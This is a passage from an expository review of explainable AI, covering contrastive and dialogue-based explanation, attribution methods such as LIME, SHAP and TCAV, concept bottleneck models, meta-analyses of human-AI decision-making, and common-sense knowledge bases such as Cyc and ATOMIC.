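Clark and Brennan think Grice's rules are flawed because they tell the speaker to compose a clear and sufficient utterance in advance, and speakers often don't know enough about the listener to do that. One person identifying an abstract figure for a partner called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone. The speaker couldn't know whether the partner would understand the description, and testing it took less effort than perfecting it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that pairs of people repair, expand or replace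 a description until both accept it, and that they try to minimise their combined effort. Researchers have begun to test language models on similar joint tasks, for instance in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

### The argument for machines

These findings support an argument about what a machine needs in order to explain its decisions:

1. An explanation answers a particular person's question, and that question contains a comparison, which the person may not state.
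2. A good answer cites a cause that differs between what happened and the comparison.
3. If the person states no comparison, the explainer has to supply one, usually the normal case. This takes everyday knowledge of what is normal.
4. A good answer also leaves out what the person already knows, so the explainer needs some idea of what that is.
5. The explainer's idea will sometimes be wrong, and often only the person's reply can reveal the mistake.
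6. So the explainer needs everyday knowledge and a way to learn what the person knows.

The riskiest assumption is that findings about how people explain things to each other also apply to explanations from machines. Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will expect human kinds of explanation from them. This is plausible, but people also learn to put up with machines that behave differently, such as automated phone menus. The conclusion doesn't require spoken or written dialogue. Miller points out that someone could ask a question by selecting part of a picture and get a picture in reply.

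### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications by adding up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 60. One applicant gets 52. The table compares her file with three others that somebody might have in mind.

| | Her file now | Her file last year | Another customer | Her file now, trial version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Existing debts | 8 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
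| Repayment record | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Time at address | 2 | 14 | 2 | 11 |
| **Total** | **52** | **64** | **62** | **61** |

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her when it approved her last year. The answer is that she has moved, so her file now shows less than a year at her address instead of nine. A bank clerk wants to know why the model refused her after approving a customer with the same income that morning, and the answer is her debts. An engineer wants to know why the live model refuses a file that a trial version approves, and the answer is that the trial version takes off fewer points for a recent move.

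All three answers are true and come from the same simple model. The choice between them depends on the question, so nobody could make it by studying the model more closely.

If the applicant only types "why was I refused?", the program has to guess which comparison she means. Miller suggests that a medical system compare the person with typical people who got the other result. Here, a typical approved customer might have 18 points for debts, so the program would give her debts as the reason. She would probably object that she had the same debts last year, and a program that could use this objection could then identify the comparison she meant.

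It could then tell her about the address. She might reply that she hasn't moved and the council renamed her street. The explanation was faithful, but the record was wrong, and only she knew. The bank can use her reply only if the program (or the clerk) has the knowledge that renaming a street does not move its residents. Correcting the record would bring her score back to 64. If the bank thanks her but leaves the score at 52, the conversation has not been an equal dialogue.

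### Rules for an explanatory dialogue

The philosopher Douglas Walton tried to write rules for explanation dialogues. As Miller summarises his work, such a dialogue has an opening, an exploration stage and a closing. If the listener challenges a claim, the explainer has to argue for it before the explanation can continue. Arioua and Croitoru turned this into a formal system that records what each party is committed to and already understands, partly to prevent circular arguments.

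Walton pays particular attention to how an explanation should end. A listener who says "I see" may be mistaken, and one who can repeat the explanation may only have memorised it. Walton therefore adds an *examination*, in which the explainer checks whether the listener has understood, on the principle that someone who understands can answer new questions. He also allows the parties to stop for practical reasons, because otherwise a listener could keep asking for another explanation forever. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, defend a similar view for both people and machines. They argue that a person or machine can pass a single test without the knowledge it was meant to detect, so it takes a series of probes to find the limits of their understanding.

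Walton's models are idealised, and Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted one based on real conversations. ("Grounded" has yet another meaning here, which is that they built their categories from the data.) They labelled the parts of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, Reddit question sessions, US Supreme Court hearings and chatbot transcripts. People rarely argued with the chatbots and almost never gave them background to a question. The researchers suspect that people did not expect a chatbot to be able to use such background. They may be right about these chatbots, which were ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, and entrants in a 2016 contest, but people may well treat current language models differently.

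In the resulting model, a dialogue starts with a question, an explanation or an argument. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The questioner can then accept the explanation, ask a follow-up or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, with its own moves for conceding and countering, and the dialogue can then return to the explanation. The questioner only has to signal understanding; the model has no examination stage to test it.

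In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested the model with 14 people who played *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program tracked the opponent's eye movements and predicted their next routes. Each player could discuss the predictions in a chat window. The players believed they were chatting with the program, but a hidden person, the "wizard", wrote its side of the conversation, following the model's rules.

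Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. The other five did not because moves overlapped, for example when a player began an argument before the previous exchange had finished. This suggests that the model describes such conversations well, but only the players could have departed from its rules, since the wizard followed them by design. The researchers do not report whether players understood the predictions better or won more games.

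In one of the printed dialogues, the wizard says that the opponent is heading from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player answers that the opponent is going to El Paso, and the wizard agrees, citing eye-tracking data that show the opponent is now looking at El Paso. The program may therefore have changed its prediction because of the new data rather than the player's correction.

### Two objections

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to building separate explanations for opaque models when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would be the model. She prefers models simple enough to understand directly. The pneumonia model supports her view, since it was readable and about as accurate as the unreadable alternatives.

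Her objection is strong against post-hoc explanation but much weaker against the argument above, because the applicant, the clerk and the engineer needed different answers even though the bank's model is about as simple as a model can be. People could also read the graph, but they couldn't learn from it why asthma seemed to lower the risk of dying.

Her proposal does change who has to do the explaining. If the clerk can read the model, the clerk can supply the everyday knowledge and hold the conversation, so the machine doesn't have to. This doesn't work if the bank has no clerks, if the model has thousands of terms, or if a simple model isn't accurate enough for the task.

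The other objection is that engineers and auditors need a true and complete account, even if it makes poor conversation. Porzel, in *Uncommon Ground*, favours explanations that adapt to the user. He suggests that a household robot should mention the fact it has least reason to think the user knows or accepts. But he concedes that in medicine or law it may matter more to give everyone the same explanation, or to describe the system's reasoning in full.

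Some of Miller's advice makes this worry seem reasonable. He suggests that if the aim is to win users' trust, an explanation's simplicity and its agreement with what they already believe may matter as much as its likelihood, or more. A bank that followed this advice could give every applicant a short, agreeable explanation that hides the real reason for its decision.

Some evidence also suggests that explanations can be too selective even for ordinary users. In a study of song recommendations that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate the explanations were and how many of the causes they covered. People understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use. Accurate but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification.

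The argument can easily include the need for a true account, as a rule that every answer must describe what the model really did. Completeness is harder to include, because an auditor wants to see the details that a considerate explainer would leave out. Step 4 is therefore the wrong advice for auditors, who need the full record of a decision as well as any answers drawn from it. They will still ask contrastive questions about that record, such as why the bank refused more people in one district than in the next.

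## What do the standard explanation methods show, and what must the reader already know?

The best-known tools for explaining machine learning models produce a score for each input, usually shown as a bar chart or a highlighted picture, and the reader has to work out what the scores mean. A good human explainer has some idea of what the listener knows and which comparison the listener has in mind, but these tools use no such information.

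### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave fairly simply near a particular input. It only needs to run the model many times, without access to its weights.

Suppose a model has labelled a photo "wolf". LIME explains this in six steps:

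1. It divides the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and describes the photo as a list of ones, with a one for each patch.
2. It makes many altered copies by changing some of the ones to zeros at random. A zero means that the patch is greyed out.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
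5. It fits a linear model to these probabilities. The linear model adds up one number per patch and may use only a few patches, for example ten.
6. It highlights the patches that raised the probability of "wolf".

For a text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches. In step 5 it looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original photo, z is an altered copy and z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros. f(z) is the real model's output for the copy, and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of that output. D measures how different the copy is from the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the difference grows.

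To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models on book and DVD reviews and limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. But these models were simple enough to read without LIME, and the result may not hold for a large neural network. They concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input. Patches also can't express every reason. If a model labels sepia photos "retro", the reason is the colour of the whole photo, not any one patch.

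LIME picks its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. Its inventors considered it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in its explanations and warns users not to overlook them.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one score per feature. They set three requirements for the scores:

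- The starting value and the scores must add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature must get a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

Only one set of scores meets all three. These are the Shapley values, which game theorists had long used to divide a team's winnings among its members. The score of feature i is

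φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is any group of features that doesn't include i, and f(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The second bracket is the amount i adds to the output when it joins the group. The first bracket weights the groups so that the total is i's average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

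Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of bleeding based on which of two drugs, A and B, they take. It predicts a risk of 10% with neither drug, 30% with only A, 20% with only B and 60% with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** |

So A receives 30 and B receives 20, which together with the starting value of 10 make 60.

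The Shapley scores don't show whether the drugs interact. Alone, drug A adds 20 points to the predicted risk and drug B adds 10, but together they add 50, so 20 points come from the combination. The Shapley formula splits those 20 points equally, which gives A a score of 30 and B a score of 20. A model without any interaction, in which A always added 30 points and B always added 20, would produce the same scores. If the doctor stops drug B, the predicted risk falls by 30 points in the first model and by 20 in the second.

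SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, applies this formula to machine learning models. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing features might take. In practice, it often takes these values from other people's records and assumes that the features are independent. This can produce impossible combinations of features. To explain a prediction about a man, for example, the program may combine his sex with a pregnancy from someone else's record. MYCIN's developers had to give it the fact that male patients are not pregnant, and a SHAP calculation that assumes independence does not use that fact.

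The number of groups also grows very quickly with the number of features. The pneumonia model's 46 features form about 70 trillion groups, too many to try. One version, Kernel SHAP, tries only a sample. Like LIME, it then fits a linear model, but it weights the sampled groups so that the result approximates the Shapley values.

A SHAP score is a comparison with an average, which may not be the comparison the reader wants. If the model that refused the loan applicant adds up points, SHAP subtracts the average customer's points from hers for each factor. This might give −10 for her debts, −7 for her address and zero for the rest, which makes her debts look like the main reason for the refusal.

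If the program compares her with last year's file, as she wanted, her address gets −12 and everything else gets zero. Both sets of scores are faithful, but a reader who doesn't know which comparison the program made could easily mistake the first set for an answer to her question.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small experiment that has become the standard example of a useful explanation. They deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photos picked so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On another 60 photos, the model answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

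Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the model's predictions. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the model had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

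| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. Some students may also have guessed why the researchers were asking again. Still, it is hard to believe that a second look alone would raise the number from 12 to 25.

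LIME highlighted some patches at the edge of a photo. For this explanation to be useful, the students had to recognise the patches as snow, and to know that snow is not part of a wolf and that a husky standing in snow is still a husky. If the task had been to tell winter photos from summer ones, the same patches would have been a reason to trust the model.

The same paper describes a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones and got 94% right in testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were atheist. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second model with many of these words removed, which scored 88.6% in testing. On web pages about religion, the second model got 69.0% right and the first 57.3%. Test scores alone would have favoured the worse model, but most online workers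 who saw the explanations picked the better one. They weren't experts in machine learning, but they knew that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Readers of the asthma graph similarly needed medical knowledge.

### Explanations in human concepts

People would rather ask whether stripes mattered than whether a particular patch of pixels did. TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, lets them ask this about a network that wasn't designed to answer it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples. To ask about stripes, the user collects some striped pictures and some random ones and runs them through the network. TCAV records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier on them to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction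 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

TCAV then takes a photo x of a zebra and calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activations for the photo, and h turns them into the zebra score. The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the zebra score changes as each activation changes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos for which S(x) is above zero. If a step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of the increase doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly for every photo would get 1.0.

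Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

Some results were reassuring, such as red mattering for fire engines. A less welcome result was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although the designers had never given the network a category for gender.

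To test the method, the researchers trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each photo, sometimes the wrong one. They then removed the words to estimate how much each network relied on the picture and how much on the caption. TCAV's scores closely matched these estimates. The researchers also showed 50 online workers saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution that marks how much each pixel mattered. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is evidence against saliency maps, but it doesn't directly compare the two methods, because nobody tested whether the workers would have understood TCAV's scores.

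Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease (grade 1), TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. After seeing the results, the doctor advising them said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance for grade 1, but TCAV offered no way to do this.

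Concept bottleneck models give her part of what she asked for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the network in two:

prediction = f(g(x))

The first part of the model, g, turns an image x into values for concepts that people have chosen. The second part, f, takes only those values as input. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and f used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite its value, and f recalculates the grade. In a network that predicts concepts as a separate output, changing one of them would have no effect on the answer.

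Using concepts reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the X-rays, with 36,369 data points, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, a program, rather than a radiologist, filled in the values from the existing labels, as if an expert had looked at every image and never made a mistake. Each correction also applies to only one image. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can make the same mistake about the next patient's bone spur.

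People put some common sense into concept bottleneck models when they choose the concepts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test photos wrong, while the best bottleneck models got 48.2% wrong. The concept list covered only the birds, which made it harder for the models to use the background as a shortcut, but they were clearly still using it, since they got almost half the photos wrong.

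Labelling concepts by hand is slow and expensive. A developer can instead take candidate concepts from the linked terms in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "a wolf has fur", or generate them with a language model. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several projects in which language models generate and refine concepts. Using a language model provides everyday knowledge with little manual work, but the results include associations along with facts. A language model could easily generate "snowy forest" for wolves, and a bottleneck with that concept would repeat the husky mistake, so a person still has to read the list and remove the bad suggestions.

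Another problem is leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a model gives "bone spur" a value of 0.91 in severe cases and 0.88 in mild ones. Both values indicate a spur, but f can learn to use the difference to tell severe cases from mild ones. When the radiologist overwrites the value with 1, that signal disappears, and her correction may make the grade less accurate. Koh and colleagues saw something like this in a model they had trained with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts. Replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error.

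*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits how much information the concepts can carry. The resulting models had little leakage on the bird photos, and each further group of corrected concepts improved their accuracy. The corrections were again simulated, so the experiments did not test whether a busy radiologist would make enough of them, and make them correctly.

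### Do the scores describe the model?

The students in the husky experiment used their own knowledge to see what was wrong with the model, but the same kind of knowledge can mislead a reader. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture, can produce a map that looks sensible but has nothing to do with the model's decision. Somebody who sees an outlined wolf will assume that the model based its decision on the wolf.

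In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change a faithful explanation. The researchers randomised all the weights at once, then gradually layer by layer, and then in single layers on their own, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels, which had no real connection to the pictures. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

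*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this result depends partly on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed the test on new images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies it to its own image model. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that the map is right.

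*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves a more general limit on attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' scores.

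In a simple example, two banks score customers only on their savings, which fall into five equally common bands, and the applicant is in band 3.

| Savings band | 1 | 2 | 3 (applicant) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Second bank's score | 30 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Both banks have an average score of 50, so savings get a SHAP value of +10 at each. If she saves a little more, her score rises to 70 at the first bank but falls to 50 at the second. A reader relying on common sense would expect saving more to help, which would be wrong at the second bank.

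The theorem shows that such pairs exist for any attribution score, if the models can be complicated enough. A person who has only the score then can't do better than random guessing about how the model behaves nearby. The assumption about complexity matters, because if the applicant knew that the bank's model was a straight line and that her savings were above average, she could infer from a score of +10 that saving more helps. The theorem shows that a score can't rule out behavior like that of the second bank's model, but not how often real models behave that way. The bank could answer her question much more directly by running the model again with her savings in band 4.

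*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature a single score fails even for very simple models if the features are correlated. It also has a positive result for methods that score groups of features. In the example of the two drugs, such a method could give 20 to A, 10 to B and another 20 to the pair, so the doctor would see the interaction.

### Do explanations help people decide?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the best-known attempt to make explanations useful to the people who work with AI systems. A progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), listed questions these users would want to ask, including why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it fails and "How do I correct an error?" LIME and SHAP mostly address the first of these questions.

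DARPA's *explainable artificial intelligence* page describes test problems in intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, and research on the psychology of explanation. The programme was to end with a library of software tools. In 2021, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Two of them worked at DARPA, so pooled results from many separate experiments are a better guide to whether explanations improve decisions.

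*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early collection of such results, covers human-AI cooperation in general. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

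This is a demanding comparison. In one experiment that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes from the review, people working alone got 55% right, the AI system alone got 73% and the team got 69%. The system helped people a great deal, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams gained when people were better than the system at the task and lost when the system was better. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision tasks, while teams creating content tended to gain. It also reports that the overall effect disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

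The newest estimate of the loss, from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), is larger, at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The paper describes a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the conclusions with very little human help. Its interval overlaps a lot with the earlier one, so the difference doesn't show that teams are getting worse. But a larger loss is what one would expect if AI systems are improving and people keep overruling them.

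These figures cover teams in general, with or without explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolates the effect of explanations. The paper pools 33 studies in which people chose between answers that could be checked as right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Improvement in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
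| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the AI system's answers. Adding explanations brought a tiny improvement of 0.09. If performance follows a bell curve, a random person who saw explanations would beat a random person who saw only the answers about 52 or 53 times in 100.

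Even this small effect may be overstated. Studies with a high risk of bias found an effect of 0.28, while those with a low risk found 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles had also found a small effect that was not significant, so tripling the number of articles has changed the result little. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals (small changes to the input that would change the answer) −0.02, but Haag found no significant difference between them.

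Explanations helped the husky students much more than they helped Haag's participants, but the studies measured different things. The students had to judge whether a model was any good, while Haag's participants had to get individual answers right. To catch a wrong answer, a person has to know something that the model got wrong, and every student knew about snow. People judging an unfamiliar task may have no such knowledge, so an explanation gives them nothing they can check. This would fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams gain when the people are better at the task. Haag prefers a different account, in which an explanation helps when its form suits the task, but his data don't show which account is right.

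Experts may also use explanations to judge themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI system. Those who first saw an explanation of the system's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more effectively. This required them to recognise which cases they were bad at, but not to find a fault in any particular answer.

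Fairness and learning are worth measuring as well as accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging human-AI teams on accuracy alone could encourage unfair decisions. Haag also had to leave out studies in which people saw the explanation only after finishing a task, to help them with the next one. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected this use. A student who learns from one explanation to check the background of every photo would benefit on later photos too, but an experiment that scores only the current answer would not measure that benefit.

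## How much common-sense knowledge do AI systems have now?

The students who recognised snow in LIME's patches used everyday knowledge that the wolf model lacked. Researchers have tried to give machines such knowledge by writing it down, collecting it from the public and training programs on text. Training on text has worked best, and language models can now answer many questions that once seemed to require common sense. It is still hard to say how much common sense they have, because the standard tests have many faults.

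### Writing it down

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to carry out John McCarthy's plan of giving a program everyday facts in formal logic. Doug Lenat's team began work on it in 1984 and by 2023 had spent about 2,000 person-years on it and entered tens of millions of facts and rules by hand.

The Cyc team found facts worth entering by looking at random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" becomes "roof", "its" refers to the barn. Cyc therefore needs entries for the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The team would generalise the first fact to "animals have heads", and then add that a horse has only one head, keeps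 it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

A simplified entry looks like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

It means that if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Most entries are true only by default, and the team can add exceptions.

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc would use this entry to work out whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc also needs the facts that a daughter is one's child, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people who see an event know who did what, a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the facts two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. This gives an argument, though not a proof, that the person is smiling. If a user asks why, Cyc prints the chain of steps with the source of every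 fact. MYCIN couldn't have done this for its tetracycline rule because nobody had entered the reasons.

Logic that can express ordinary sentences is very slow to reason with. Cyc reasons faster by using over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, such as one that stores chains of locations in advance and can immediately look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

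Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that it handles English less well than ChatGPT. Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, so Jedi can exist in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. John Sowa complained in the chat log of Ontolog Forum's *Overview of Commonsense Knowledge and Explanation* (2018) that after 34 years the team still had to write a new microtheory for every application. His remark was informal, but it describes the kind of brittleness that Cyc was supposed to fix.

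Yejin Choi, who works on rival methods, told Communications of the ACM that other researchers cannot easily assess proprietary projects like Cyc. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) had to leave Cyc out when they compared collections of common-sense knowledge in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, because its research licence no longer existed and a commercial one cost over $1 million.

### Collecting it from people

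ConceptNet and ATOMIC replace logic with short phrases that anyone can write. Each entry is a triple, made of two phrases and a relation between them:

- take a nap / Causes / have energy
- X gets X's car repaired / xIntent / to maintain the car

ConceptNet combines contributions from the public with existing dictionaries and databases. Its English part has 3.4 million triples, but about 90% of them record word meanings or categories, such as that a mango is a fruit. ATOMIC has about 880,000 triples on social life, which describe what people intend, need, feel and do next. All of them came from paid online workers.

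Hwang and colleagues combined ATOMIC with a selected part of ConceptNet and new material to make ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples. Some of the new triples describe obstacles, such as a cat allergy for someone who wants to adopt a cat. Others describe uses of objects, including odd ones like wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. To check quality, the researchers had three online workers judge each of 3,000 random triples from each collection.

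| Collection | Where its triples come from | Judged true or likely |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | Online workers, ATOMIC and part of ConceptNet | 91.3% |
| ConceptNet, common-sense part | The public and existing databases | 88.6% |
| ATOMIC | Online workers | 88.5% |
| TransOMCS | A program that extracts them from web text | 41.7% |

TransOMCS is by far the largest, with over 18 million triples, but more than half of those sampled were wrong or far-fetched. People write much better triples, but they can't write enough. Only 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples also appear in ConceptNet, and only 0.3% of those in ConceptNet's common-sense part appear in ATOMIC. The real overlap is higher, because the comparison counted only near-identical wording and would miss many paraphrases. The two collections also cover different subjects, but if either came close to covering everyday life, they would surely overlap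 more. Hwang and colleagues conclude that hand-made collections will never cover every situation a program might meet.

Triples are also a crude way to record knowledge. A fact like "two horses never share a head" is hard to express as a triple, and Lenat complains that such simple relations can't express what people believe about each other's beliefs. Choi answers that ordinary language is more expressive than logic, and that more people can contribute if they don't have to learn a formal notation.

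### Learning it from text

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, used triples to train a language model instead of storing them for a program to look up. They started with GPT, an early model that had already learned to continue text, and trained it further on triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The model received the first phrase and the relation, and had to produce the last phrase. Training minimised

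L = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the words xₜ of the last phrase, and P is the probability that the model gives to each correct word after seeing everything before it. With "take a nap" and "Causes" as input, training makes "have energy" more likely.

COMET can complete triples about events that nobody has entered. For ATOMIC events absent from its training, people accepted 77.5% of its completions, compared with 86.2% of those that workers wrote. For ConceptNet, they accepted 91.7% of its completions. When COMET had to give ten completions for each ATOMIC event, people accepted only 56.5%. The same network without GPT's earlier training on text scored 49.5% on that test, so ordinary text had evidently taught COMET something useful about everyday life.

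Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models in 2020. GPT-3, working from a few examples, completed 73.0% of ATOMIC 2020 triples acceptably. A version of COMET less than a four-hundredth of its size completed 84.5%. This seemed to support making triples by hand, but the researchers noted that the models may already have learned much of the knowledge from text, and that the triples may have taught them how to express it. If so, developers could extract the knowledge in other ways. The 2020 scores don't show how well today's models would do.

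A large language model stores whatever it has learned about naps or cats in its weights, not in separate entries, so a developer cannot look up a fact, check it and correct it as with Cyc or ConceptNet. Text is also an odd source of common sense, because writers leave out what everybody knows. Lenat and Marcus observe that a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions, but not the answer.

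Knowledge learned this way can be patchy. When Lenat and Marcus tried ChatGPT in 2023, it said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. When they then asked whether he dies during the play, it said there was no way to know. In Cyc, one general rule about death would cover both questions, if someone had entered it.

### The Winograd schema

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that looked very hard to cheat. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original pair of sentences. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". The other sentence only changes "feared" to "advocated".

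In the first sentence "they" means the councilmen, and in the second it means the demonstrators. The sentences differ by only one word, so grammar doesn't show which group is meant. A reader seems to need to know why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque's own best-known example is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one version and too small in the other.

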